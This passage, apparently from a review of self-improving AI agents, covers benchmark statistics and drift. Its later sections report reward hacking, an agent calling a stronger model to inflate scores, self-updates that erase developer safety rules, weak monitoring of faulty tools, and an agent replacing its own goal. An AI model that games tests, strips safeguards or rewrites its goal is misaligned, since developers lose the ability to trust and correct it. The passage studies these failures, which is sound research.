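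The choice of improver made little difference. Averaged over three task agents, the best and worst of seven improvers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of the three benchmarks, and no improver was best on all of them. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one SkillsBench task, an Opus agent repeatedly failed to filter out a certain kind of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill that prescribed the same steps, and either skill fixed the problem.

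The choice of task agent mattered far more. The table shows each model's best gain on SWE-bench Verified, how often it loaded a skill on SkillsBench, and how often it followed the skill once loaded.

| Task agent | SWE-bench score before updates | Gain (points) | Loaded a skill | Followed a loaded skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
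| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The weakest model had the most room to improve but often failed to load a skill, or loaded it and then ignored it. In one case it treated the skill as a finished script and gave up when the script failed, without trying the alternative steps the skill listed. The strongest models followed skills well but had little room to improve. Models in between gained the most on SWE-bench, though Haiku gained the most on SkillsBench, at 15.1 points.

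Models that were much better at the tasks did not write much better updates, which counts against the compounding argument. If a large improvement in task skill has so little effect on the quality of the next change, the feedback from one to the other is weak. However, Lin, Wu and colleagues compared base models, not earlier and later scaffolds around one model, and their improvers wrote mostly short pieces of advice. Rewriting an editing tool or an improver is harder, and a better model may have a larger advantage there.

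The result also seems to conflict with Hyperagents, where a better improver raised imp@50 from 0.0 to 0.62. Different starting points may explain the conflict. Lin, Wu and colleagues gave every model the same working procedure for reading records and writing updates, while the very simple first hyperagent had almost no procedure. A system may gain much more from acquiring a sensible procedure than from refining it. Self-modification would then bring a large early benefit and level off, which fits the 200-round result on maths grading.

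### How far the base model sets the limit

The earliest experiments suggested that self-made improvements build on one another only when the model is capable enough. Zelikman and colleagues tested the Self-Taught Optimizer with three models, using the same program and puzzles for each. Its average performance on new parity puzzles rose from round to round with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model.

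A scaffold can also add little when the underlying model is already strong. Robeyns and colleagues saw little gain from SICA on reasoning tasks, where the model already did well by itself. SICA also tended to stick with a poor first idea, which shows that past changes can affect later ones without improving them.

Many of these experiments used models that are now old, and each new model raises the limit on what an agent can achieve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent gained 9.5 points, with no change to its code, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model it had evolved with. That gain came from Anthropic's training of the model, not from the agent's changes to itself. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that revising an improver cannot enlarge the set of problems computable from given resources, though this does not limit how quickly practical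 performance can improve.

### Outside optimizers and self-modifying agents compared directly

In 2024 Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search on four benchmarks. Gödel Agent scored 64.2 in maths to Meta Agent Search's 53.4, and the two were within two points on reading, general knowledge and science. The maths lead does not show that self-modification was responsible, because Gödel Agent's error handling alone added more points than that lead, and a fixed improver can also have good error handling.

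More recently, *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared Agentic Harness Engineering, whose fixed improver edits a set list of components, with Hyperagents, which can rewrite all their own code. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for ten rounds, with 15 practice attempts per round and separate test tasks. The table also includes a hand-written agent and the researchers' own system, also called ADIAS. Token counts cover what the model read and wrote while improving the agent, not while attempting tasks.

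| Test | Written by hand | Agentic Harness Engineering | Hyperagents | ADIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer returns (τ-bench) | 75.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 81.3 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 70.9 | 78.4 | 69.4 | 94.0 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 38.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 91.0 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 39.1 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 38.1 | 42.6 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
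| Average | 52.2 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 78.4 |
| Tokens, customer returns (millions) | – | 4.4 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Tokens, household tasks (millions) | – | 3.9 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Of the two established systems, Hyperagents has the higher average with similar token use, but almost all of its lead comes from the crafting game. Without that game, Hyperagents averages 59.3 and Agentic Harness Engineering 58.6. Both systems averaged 68.0 on customer returns across four models. On household tasks, Jiang and colleagues repeated the entire search three times, and the fixed improver averaged 81.1 against 71.6.

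Jiang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a trade-off. An improver that can rewrite everything can reach better designs, such as a new kind of memory, but it has far more bad designs to search through. Limiting it to a fixed list of components makes the search easier but rules out some good designs.

ADIAS beat both by keeping a list of recurring faults, along with the fixes it had tried for each and whether they worked. It chose which version to build on according to the faults it was targeting. On the three benchmarks where the researchers tested its parts, replacing the list with a raw archive of past versions lowered the average from 88.8 to 52.7. This reduced version used nearly as many tokens, so ADIAS's extra token use does not explain its success. ADIAS also had the advantage of a single search for public information about each task before it started. Without that search,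 its average on the same three benchmarks was 72.9, still above Hyperagents' 68.3.

ADIAS can edit some of its own code for diagnosing faults and planning repairs, so its improver is not entirely fixed. The edits Jiang and colleagues describe are small, such as putting repair plans into a standard format. The list of faults, which people designed, made a larger difference than Hyperagents' freedom to rewrite their own improver. But ten rounds give that freedom little time to produce gains. In the worked example, the compounding improver was only six points ahead by then.

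## What a test result says about an agent that keeps changing

Many of the comparisons in the last section rest on differences of a few benchmark points, which can mean very little depending on what was tested. A published percentage may describe one fixed agent, a procedure that produces agents, or an agent that changes while it works through the tasks. Each needs a different experiment, even on the same benchmark.

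| What the test measures | What to repeat | What to hold out | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agent | The test, with the same files and settings | Tasks that played no part in proposing or choosing its changes | How often this agent succeeds on tasks like these |
| A procedure that produces agents | The whole search, from the first agent onwards | Tasks that no run of the search used | How good an agent the procedure usually produces, and at what cost |
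| An agent that changes during the test | The whole sequence of tasks, in several orders | A separate set for a frozen copy of the final version | How well the agent does over such a sequence, under the same rules about learning |

### One fixed agent

A fixed agent's score varies from test to test because its answers do, and it would vary again with a different sample of tasks. If the agent succeeds at a rate $p$ and the test has $n$ tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true rate) is

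$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

SICA's score on SWE-bench went from 0.44 at version 12 to 0.27 at version 13 and 0.53 at version 14. Robeyns and colleagues used the same 50 tasks each time. The standard error for version 12 is $\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56 / 50} = 0.070$, or about 7 percentage points, and the other two are similar. The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its standard error is larger, about 9.4 points.

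The fall of 17 points is therefore 1.8 standard errors. Two tests of an unchanged agent would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. The rise of 26 points is 2.8 standard errors, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. But the run has 15 steps from one version to the next, and the chance of at least one 26-point jump by luck alone is roughly 10%. So the whole fall could be noise, and some of the recovery probably is too. Versions 12 and 14 differ by less than one standard error, which is too little to justify preferring version 14.

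The formula treats the 50 tasks as a fresh sample each time, which overstates the noise in a repeat on the same tasks. Suppose the agent always solves or always fails 30 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. The standard error is then $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}/50$, or 4.5 points, and version 13 looks like a real failure. Testing version 13 on the 50 tasks again would have helped to settle the question. At the published average of $1.66 per problem, it would have cost about $83, in a project that cost $7,000.

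Choosing the best of many scores biases the result upward. If all 16 versions of SICA had been equally good, and each score had a standard error of 7 points, the highest score would on average have been about 12 points above the true rate.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 16 runs of two systems that improve an agent's prompts or skills. Each round tested candidates once per task and kept those that scored higher, and the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers then tested every version eight times on the same tasks, the measured gains fell to between +0.4 and −3.2 points. More attempts at the old tasks were enough to discover this, but held-out tasks are still needed to find out whether a real gain extends beyond the tasks that shaped the agent.

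### Staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine

More attempts cost money, so a search that produces 80 agents can't test them all thoroughly. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in three stages, of 10, 60 and 200 tasks, and reserves the longest for the leading candidates. Halving the standard error of a score takes four times as many tasks. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the standard error is 16 percentage points after 10 tasks, 6.5 after 60 and 3.5 after 200.

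Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks would take 16,000 attempts. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 agents passed the first stage, so the first two stages took about 2,850 attempts. If ten agents had reached the last stage, the total would have been 4,250, or about a quarter of the 16,000.

This saving causes some wrong decisions. The threshold for the last stage, 40% of the first 60 tasks, is a rule of thumb that Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose after seeing the noise in early runs. An agent with a true rate of 45% will miss it about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 35% will pass about one time in six. The random selection of parents also gives a 60-task score the same weight as a 200-task score, so a lucky agent can get more children than its true rate justifies.

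This margin of error hardly matters during a search, because a badly chosen parent wastes only one round. It matters more when deciding what to release, and even a test of 200 tasks has a margin of about 7 points either way.

### A procedure that produces agents

To show that one way of improving agents is better than another, researchers have to repeat the whole search. Zeng and colleagues divide the variance of a score into two parts:

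$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in testing one finished agent, and $\tau^2$ is the real variation between agents from separate runs of the same procedure. Testing one agent many times reduces the effect of $\sigma$ but reveals nothing about $\tau$. Suppose two procedures really differ by $\Delta$ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need at least

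$$N = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$$

runs of each. On Terminal-Bench, the typical standard deviation for one run and one test is about 4.1 points. To detect a difference of 3.4 points, researchers need $2 \times (2.8/3.4)^2 \times 4.1^2$, or about 23 runs of each procedure.

New methods led their strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points in 171 results from nine papers. Only six of those results were averaged over more than one run of the search. In a simulation with one run per method, Zeng and colleagues picked the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly concludes that a few attempts are enough to select a good piece of work from coding agents, but ranking agent configurations takes tens of runs.

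A search also uses a lot of computing, so it should be compared with other uses of that computing. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Agentic Harness Engineering for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gave the unchanged starting agent five attempts at each task. The starting agent averaged 72.3% across three models when the model had to choose among its own five attempts without seeing any test results. The evolved agents averaged 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% that the starting agent got with one attempt.

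When the benchmark's tests picked a correct attempt from several, the starting agent reached 82.0%, compared with 69.7% for a single attempt by the evolved agents. That comparison is less useful in practice, because a user with a new bug rarely has tests that would identify the right answer. The search was also shorter than the one Lin and colleagues ran, which had ten rounds and two attempts per task. But the comparison does show how easily the benefit of extra attempts can be mistaken for a better design. In long games that require the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules, changing the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

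### An agent that changes during the test

If the agent carries its changes from one task to the next, the score depends on the order of the tasks. Let $a_k$ be the agent after $k$ tasks, $R$ its result on a task (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $F$ the changes it makes while working on one. Its score on the sequence $q_1, \ldots, q_N$ is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R(a_{k-1}, q_k), \qquad a_k = F(a_{k-1}, q_k)$$

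Suppose the bug fixer solves 50% of its tasks until a 900-line file prompts it to write a line editor, and 70% after that. If that file comes up in task 10 of 100, the agent's expected score is 68%. If it comes up in task 90, the expected score is 52%. The agent and the tasks are the same in both cases, and a frozen copy from the end of either sequence would solve 70% of new tasks.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested how task order affects web-browsing agents that keep notes on earlier tasks. These agents revise their memory, not their code, but the same equation applies. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, the agent without notes solved 54.8%. With a memory method called ReasoningBank, it solved 56.3% in the benchmark's usual order, which tends to begin with easy tasks. The gain was not statistically significant over three runs.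 When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent with notes did 4.5 percentage points worse than the agent without them.

Some of the notes contained bad advice. For example, the agent repeatedly advised itself to use a site's programming interface, although it could only use a browser. A bad note from an early task can mislead the agent on every later one, so the tasks are no longer independent and the standard error formula does not apply. One pass through all 812 tasks counts as a single observation of how the agent learns. Adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

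Researchers also have to specify when the agent may learn and from what. Ye and colleagues gave the memory system the true result of each task, which a deployed agent often never finds out. If the agent may retry a task after learning from its result, the second score measures something different from the first. Changes may also carry over to the next task or be discarded. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after every bug, so the order of the bugs makes no difference, but it would if the agent kept them. To repeat a test, other researchers need the initial agent, the task order, the update history, the evaluator version and the rejected changes, all of which *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report preserve.

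A result of this kind supports a claim about the agent's average performance over many task orders. To predict how the agent will do next month, developers can freeze a copy at the end of the run and test it on new tasks, but the new result applies only to that copy.

### When a score rises for another reason

An agent that can edit everything can change what researchers meant to test. Yin and colleagues also tried a version of Gödel Agent without restrictions, and its scores rose mainly because it called a stronger model for help. The experiment was supposed to keep the model $\theta$ fixed and measure changes to the scaffold $\Sigma$, but the agent replaced $\theta$ because that was easier. The scores correctly describe the whole program, including the stronger model, but they are not evidence of a better scaffold.

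Developers can prevent this by not letting the agent choose its model. In SelfSearch, for example, a fixed program outside the editable code controls the model, its reasoning effort and its spending limits. If the agent can choose its model, developers should record which models it called and how much it spent, and give the comparison agent the same resources.

A score can also rise because the benchmark rewards something trivial. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest published gains on twelve benchmarks and looked for a one-sentence instruction that might explain each gain. Adding that instruction to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction often told the agent to use the answer format that the scoring program expected. After they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

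*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares agents' gains on a public set of tests with their gains on a held-out set. The agents repeatedly revised either programs for graphics chips, from KernelBench, or solutions to algorithmic problems, from ALE-Bench. They could see their results on the public tests but could not see the held-out tests. The study covered three models, five agent configurations and thousands of runs.

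In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the public score improved but the hidden score did not. This happened more often with longer optimization, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agent to criticise its own work lowered the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not help consistently on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

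The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, a broad definition that also covers a change made in good faith that happens to help only on the public tests. The agents were improving other programs, not themselves, so the study cannot show what happens when later versions of an agent inherit such a change. But a self-modifying agent has the same measurement problem, and the trend is a reason not to judge a long run by the score that guided it.

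### How long a result stays valid

Even a sound test describes the agent as it was on the day. Suppose an agent passes a thorough test and then edits itself 50 times without another one. If each edit has a 2% chance of a hidden regression, meaning that it makes something worse without any visible sign, and the edits are independent, the chance that none has occurred is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

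If each edit has a 2% chance of causing a regression, the chance of having none after 34 edits is about even. Exo made 16 edits in a single RuneScape task, which at the same rate would leave a 72% chance of no regression. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for agents like these. Still, small risks add up quickly over many edits, and a fairly good check can help a lot. If a test after each edit caught four out of five regressions, the chance of having none after 50 edits would rise from 36% to 82%.

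A regression may affect only rare tasks, and a later edit may repair it. Other edits may improve the agent, so the old score is not necessarily too high. But that score describes an earlier version of the agent, and each edit makes it a weaker guide to the current one.

### Testing every edit for regressions

The system in *Self-Harness* tests each proposed edit on two sets of tasks. The improver sees records of failures from one set but never sees the other. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ are the changes in the number of successful attempts on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

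$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0$$

An edit that gains ten tasks on one set and loses one on the other fails the test. This is stricter than looking at the total, but the sets are small, with 43 and 21 tasks on Terminal-Bench and two attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, an edit with no effect would pass about 28% of the time, and an edit that lowered the success rate by 5 points would pass about 10% of the time.

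The rule makes it unlikely that either measured score will fall, because the unseen tasks also help decide which edits survive. The higher scores of all nine final agents on both sets are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, although the largest gains, of 30 or 40 points, are far too big to be luck. The system also merges all the edits that pass in a round, and the published algorithm adopts the merged version without comparing it with the old one.

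*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that an agent keeping every change that raises its score is like a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes the winners. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, small models revised their own prompts and kept any change that scored higher on 40 problems. They accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems.

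PACE replaces this rule with a kind of bet. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change when the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, and with one loss it takes ten wins. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues. PACE accepted almost no changes in the same experiment.

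The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so testing 50 useless candidates could still lead to two or three false acceptances. A cautious rule also rejects some small but real improvements. ZayxShawn tested the method only on prompt edits made by models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The method would also work for code, because it needs only paired results.

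Testing every edit may still miss a slow decline. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes an optimizer that edited a GPT-5.4 agent over 15 rounds, using 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The system checked each edit for questions the agent could no longer answer. The agent scored 73.8% at the start, matched that in round 4, its best round, and ended at 49.5%. The main results list this run as a gain of 0.0 points because they report the best round rather than the last.

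*HarnessX* attributes this to many edits that did damage too small for the test to detect. The agent had two attempts at each question and passed if either succeeded. If its success rate per attempt on a question falls from 90% to 60%, its chance of passing falls only from 99% to 84%. Several edits can weaken the agent this way before it fails a question, and by then it is hard to tell which edit was responsible.

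To fix this, the team kept several versions, improved each separately and sent each question to the version with the best record. This method reached 87.4% and did not decline. However, every round used the same questions, so it's unclear how useful the records would be for choosing a version to answer new ones.

Better records would help to trace such a decline. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes recording, for every edit, the failure it targets, the expected improvement, what it must not break, which test could prove it wrong and how to undo it. Agentic Harness Engineering already records predictions like these, but it failed to predict most of the breakages its edits caused, so these records can't replace the tests.

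### Judging edits with little or no task testing

Other methods from 2026 use different evidence to decide which edits to keep. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) predict how good an edit will be before running it. At the start of each search, they test 96 edits and fit a simple formula to the results. Its inputs are the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. In each later round, the formula ranks eight proposals and the system tests only the top one.

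The method's predictions still rely on task tests, but of earlier edits. They are weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured quality (1 would be a perfect ranking). The method does not save any tests, because the first 96 edits use most of the test budget. With the same number of tests, its final agents scored 87.0% on held-out programming problems with GPT-4o, compared with 85.1% when parents were chosen the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way. Darzi and colleagues repeated each search twelve times, but the uncertainty range for the difference still includes zero.

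SelfSearch is guided only by whatever checks the agent runs and the records of earlier self-edits, including failed commands and the code changes that followed. It has no task scores. Yang and colleagues argue that editing an agent uses the same skills as other programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding faults. If so, trouble during an edit may show what would help the agent with other programming tasks. In the run with GPT models, both lines of agents soon acquired the two familiar improvements, a tool for replacing exact text and one for viewing part of a file.

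The study ran one search for GPT models and one for DeepSeek models, and tested two final agents from each. On Terminal-Bench, one GPT agent improved from 43.8% to 55.1%, while the other reached only 44.9%. On 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both DeepSeek agents rose from 81.7% to 86.7%, or six more tasks. The average with a fixed improver was 83.8%, and the difference is too small to interpret without repeated searches. The cost savings are more convincing. The DeepSeek search cost about $4, roughly half as much as two searches guided by test scores, and its agents did about as well.

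*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that judges changes mainly by reading code. ELITE proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each one separately. The model then compares the seven programs, decides which changes work well together and writes one new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new version compiles, can call its tools and completes a basic run, but the decision doesn't use any benchmark tasks.

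All the systems in the next table used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages of three complete runs. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, but none of the systems used the other two benchmarks in this way.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
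| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 8 |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | – |

ELITE's Pro score is a fairer estimate than the other systems' scores because its search never used the Pro tasks. The two Gödel machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. In a single run of another variant, the system tested the seven programs on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one. That program scored 91.7% on Pro, higher than ELITE, because it had been selected using Pro tasks, but it did worse than ELITE on both other benchmarks.

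Reading code can replace some testing because the base model's training covered many programming tools. A model trained on thousands of file editors can identify, without a benchmark, that overwriting 900 lines to change one is a poor method. This background is probably most useful early on, while the faults are obvious. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more updates added only 5 points.

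The automatic checks also matter, as the last row of the table shows, but they confirm only that a program runs. When the researchers later tested every accepted version, two of the five updates had lowered the score. A developer who released the agent after one of those updates would have had no warning from the search that it was worse than the previous version.

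## How repeated self-modification departs from what was intended

A bad update does more damage when the agent that received it also writes the next one. Over many updates, an agent's behaviour, abilities or rules may gradually depart from what its developers intended. This is called drift, and it can happen even if every change looks reasonable by itself.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, define a loss of safety in a way that developers can measure. Let $\psi(y, c_q)$ be 1 if the agent's behaviour $y$ on task $q$ satisfies the safety rule $c_q$, and 0 if it breaks the rule. The safety of an agent $\mathcal{A}$ is its average over the tasks $\mathcal{Q}$ that it may get:

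$$J(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{Q}}\left[\psi(y, c_q)\right]$$

The agent has become less safe after $K$ updates if $J(\mathcal{A}_K) < J(\mathcal{A}_0)$. The comparison is with the original agent, not the previous version, because small losses add up. Forty updates that each lower $J$ by half a percentage point lower it by 20 points in total, but a test of 200 tasks would be too noisy to detect any single drop.

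The same comparison works if $\psi$ records another property, such as whether the agent fixed the bug or whether it can still edit its own code. An agent can get worse at its task, lose the ability to keep improving, lose rules its developers wrote in, or come to pursue something the developers did not want. These don't always happen together. For example, a bug-fixing agent may solve more bugs every month but stop asking permission before deleting files.

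Offline search can also produce agents that perform badly, break rules or pursue the wrong goal. These flaws stay fixed in the agent the search produces, while a flaw in a self-modifying agent can also affect how that agent writes its next change.

### Getting worse at the task

Yin and colleagues ran Gödel Agent's self-improvement process 100 times on maths questions. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of the runs, and 14% finished with a worse policy than they started with. The starting policy was only a prompt to reason step by step, so finishing below it is a clear failure. The 14% does not count any runs that ended above their starting score but well below their best.

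Developers can guard against a bad search by repeating it and keeping the best result. If each run independently has a 14% chance of ending worse than it began, the chance that six runs all do so is less than 1 in 100,000. This safeguard isn't available for an agent that modifies itself while working for a user, because it gets only one run.

Results depend heavily on the base model. When Zelikman and colleagues ran the Self-Taught Optimizer 25 times with GPT-3.5, only 12% of the runs gained at least 3%.

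An agent can decline through repeated modification even when something else makes the changes. In *HarnessX*, an outside optimizer gradually damaged the agent it was editing, but the optimizer itself did not get worse at editing. An agent that modifies itself may lose that skill as well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that when the Darwin Gödel Machine always built on its newest version, a poor change made later improvements harder to achieve.

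### Losing the ability to improve

Four of the 100 Gödel Agent runs ended unexpectedly, typically when the agent edited its own improvement procedure and could no longer continue. These failures are at least easy to notice, because the process stops.

An improver that still runs but works badly is harder to detect. With GPT-3.5, the Self-Taught Optimizer sometimes proposed methods that left the solution to a task unharmed but damaged the improver. One such method had a low probability of randomly replacing text in each line. If that probability were 1%, a ten-line solution would be left unchanged 90% of the time, but a 100-line improver only 37% of the time. A method can therefore pass a test on short programs even though it will probably break the longer improver that uses it.

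The Darwin Gödel Machine discards new agents that can't edit code, which guards against the worst cases but doesn't measure how good an agent's future edits will be. In Hyperagents, the improver is separate from the task agent and the score measures only the task agent, so the improver could get worse without immediately affecting the score.

An agent can sometimes best serve its own goal by giving up its ability to improve. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in this environment may delete most of its slower software, including the part that searches for improvements. Developers who expect new kinds of work later would have to include that work in the goal.

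An offline improver cannot lose its abilities this way, because nothing changes its code. The agent it delivers may be bad at programming, but the developers can run the original improver again.

### Losing rules that developers wrote in

A rule in a scaffold is text or code, so an agent that can edit the scaffold can remove the rule. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, rewritten improvers often left out limits that Zelikman and colleagues had put in the first improver.

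An agent can also weaken a rule without deleting it. Suppose a user working on a throwaway project tells the bug fixer to stop asking for permission before every edit, and the agent adds "always edit without asking" to its standing instructions. A month later, it edits a live payment system without asking. The original instruction to confirm risky changes may still be in the file, but the newer rule takes priority.

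*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism of drift. An update's success is evidence that it was useful in one setting, but does not give the agent permission to use it everywhere. If the selection process leaves out relevant limits or counterexamples, it may keep updates that are safe only in the setting where they began. The paper does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

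Das and colleagues tested for this kind of drift in a simulated personal assistant with access to email, calendars, health records and finances. Each test sequence began with five ordinary tasks. The assistant received feedback on whether it had completed them, and could update its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switched off updates and gave it five tasks that tested whether it would respect a safety rule. All five could be completed safely. For comparison, a copy that had never updated itself did the same tasks.

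Across three base models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. But the updated agents broke a safety rule in 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies broke none.

The gap of 316 to zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for sequences that would produce it. They started with safety tasks that the unchanged agent passed, then revised the wording up to five times to find cases where only the updated agent failed. Across all versions, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%). This comparison is fairer, but it uses tasks from the same search, so even the eight-point difference may not apply to ordinary use. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how often useful updates cause safety failures than of the fact that they can.

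The failures varied with what the agent could edit. When agents updated their standing instructions, a new rule containing words such as "always" or "all future" often overrode the safety instructions at the top. Tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the selected sequences, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

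Offline search could also produce a faulty tool, but every user would then get the same fault, and the developers could correct it with one new release. Agents that update themselves separately may each develop different faults, depending on the tasks their users gave them. A bad rule may also affect later self-modification. For example, an agent that has learned to skip confirmations might skip the checks on its next edit.

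### Pursuing something else

After many rounds of selection, an agent may effectively pursue something other than the goal in its instructions. SICA's selection rule, for example, rewarded low cost and speed as well as correct answers. Robeyns and colleagues chose these criteria deliberately, but a benchmark can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted, as in the many runs where the public score rose but the hidden score did not.

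In a side experiment on a reliability problem, one Darwin Gödel Machine lineage got a perfect score without solving the problem, while another made real progress but scored lower.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. The selection rule could cause this. An agent that exploits a weakness in the benchmark scores higher, so the outer loop is more likely to choose it as a parent. Its children inherit the behaviour, and some may extend it. Offline search has the same weakness, because its improver may copy high-scoring designs from the archive. In a self-modifying system, the behaviour can also become part of the improver, for example as a stored note about what raises the score.

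The standard for judging changes may also drift. *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) describes how a test that an agent writes for one task may become a permanent regression test and later influence which benchmarks the developers use. Earlier versions of the agent would then have helped set the standard for later ones. The paper reports no experiments, but AgentEvolver already lets the agent that revises a component choose the tests for it. Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine prevent this drift by using a fixed evaluator.

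### Growing complexity

All these kinds of drift become harder to notice as the code grows. Yin and colleagues suggest that as an agent becomes more complex, the intelligence it needs to understand itself may grow exponentially. It might understand all of its own code at first and lose that understanding later. They haven't tested when this would happen, and newer models can read far more code than the ones they used.

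Offline search can also produce a scaffold that is hard to read, but the program that improves the scaffold does not grow with each round. A self-modifying agent has to understand its own additions before it can safely change them, and the people checking the agent have to understand them too.

Which part of itself an agent changes also affects how easily a monitor can catch harmful outputs. Das and colleagues built an automatic monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of danger, and tested it on the model Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 90.0% of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions and 88.9% from agents that had changed their memory. It caught only 54.8% from agents that had changed their tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the tool the agent is about to use is faulty.

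### When an agent has reason to keep its goal

In theory, an agent such as the Gödel machine can rewrite itself many times without changing what it pursues, as long as it first proves that each change is useful by its current goal. Schmidhuber points out that the proof must also cover all the later changes that this change makes possible. Otherwise, a harmless change could lead to a destructive one.

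In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out more generally when an agent has reason to keep its goal. In their model, each action can affect the world and change how the agent will choose its future actions. They compared three agents that judge the future differently.

Their example is a chess program whose goal is to win, and which discovers it can replace that goal with one that is always fully satisfied. Suppose it currently earns 0.6 points per game for winning, and would earn only 0.1 under the old goal if it stopped trying to win. The new goal gives one point per game regardless of the result. If each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, one point per game, continued indefinitely, totals 10. The three agents would value the options as follows.

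| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to play later games | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Cares only about its own survival |
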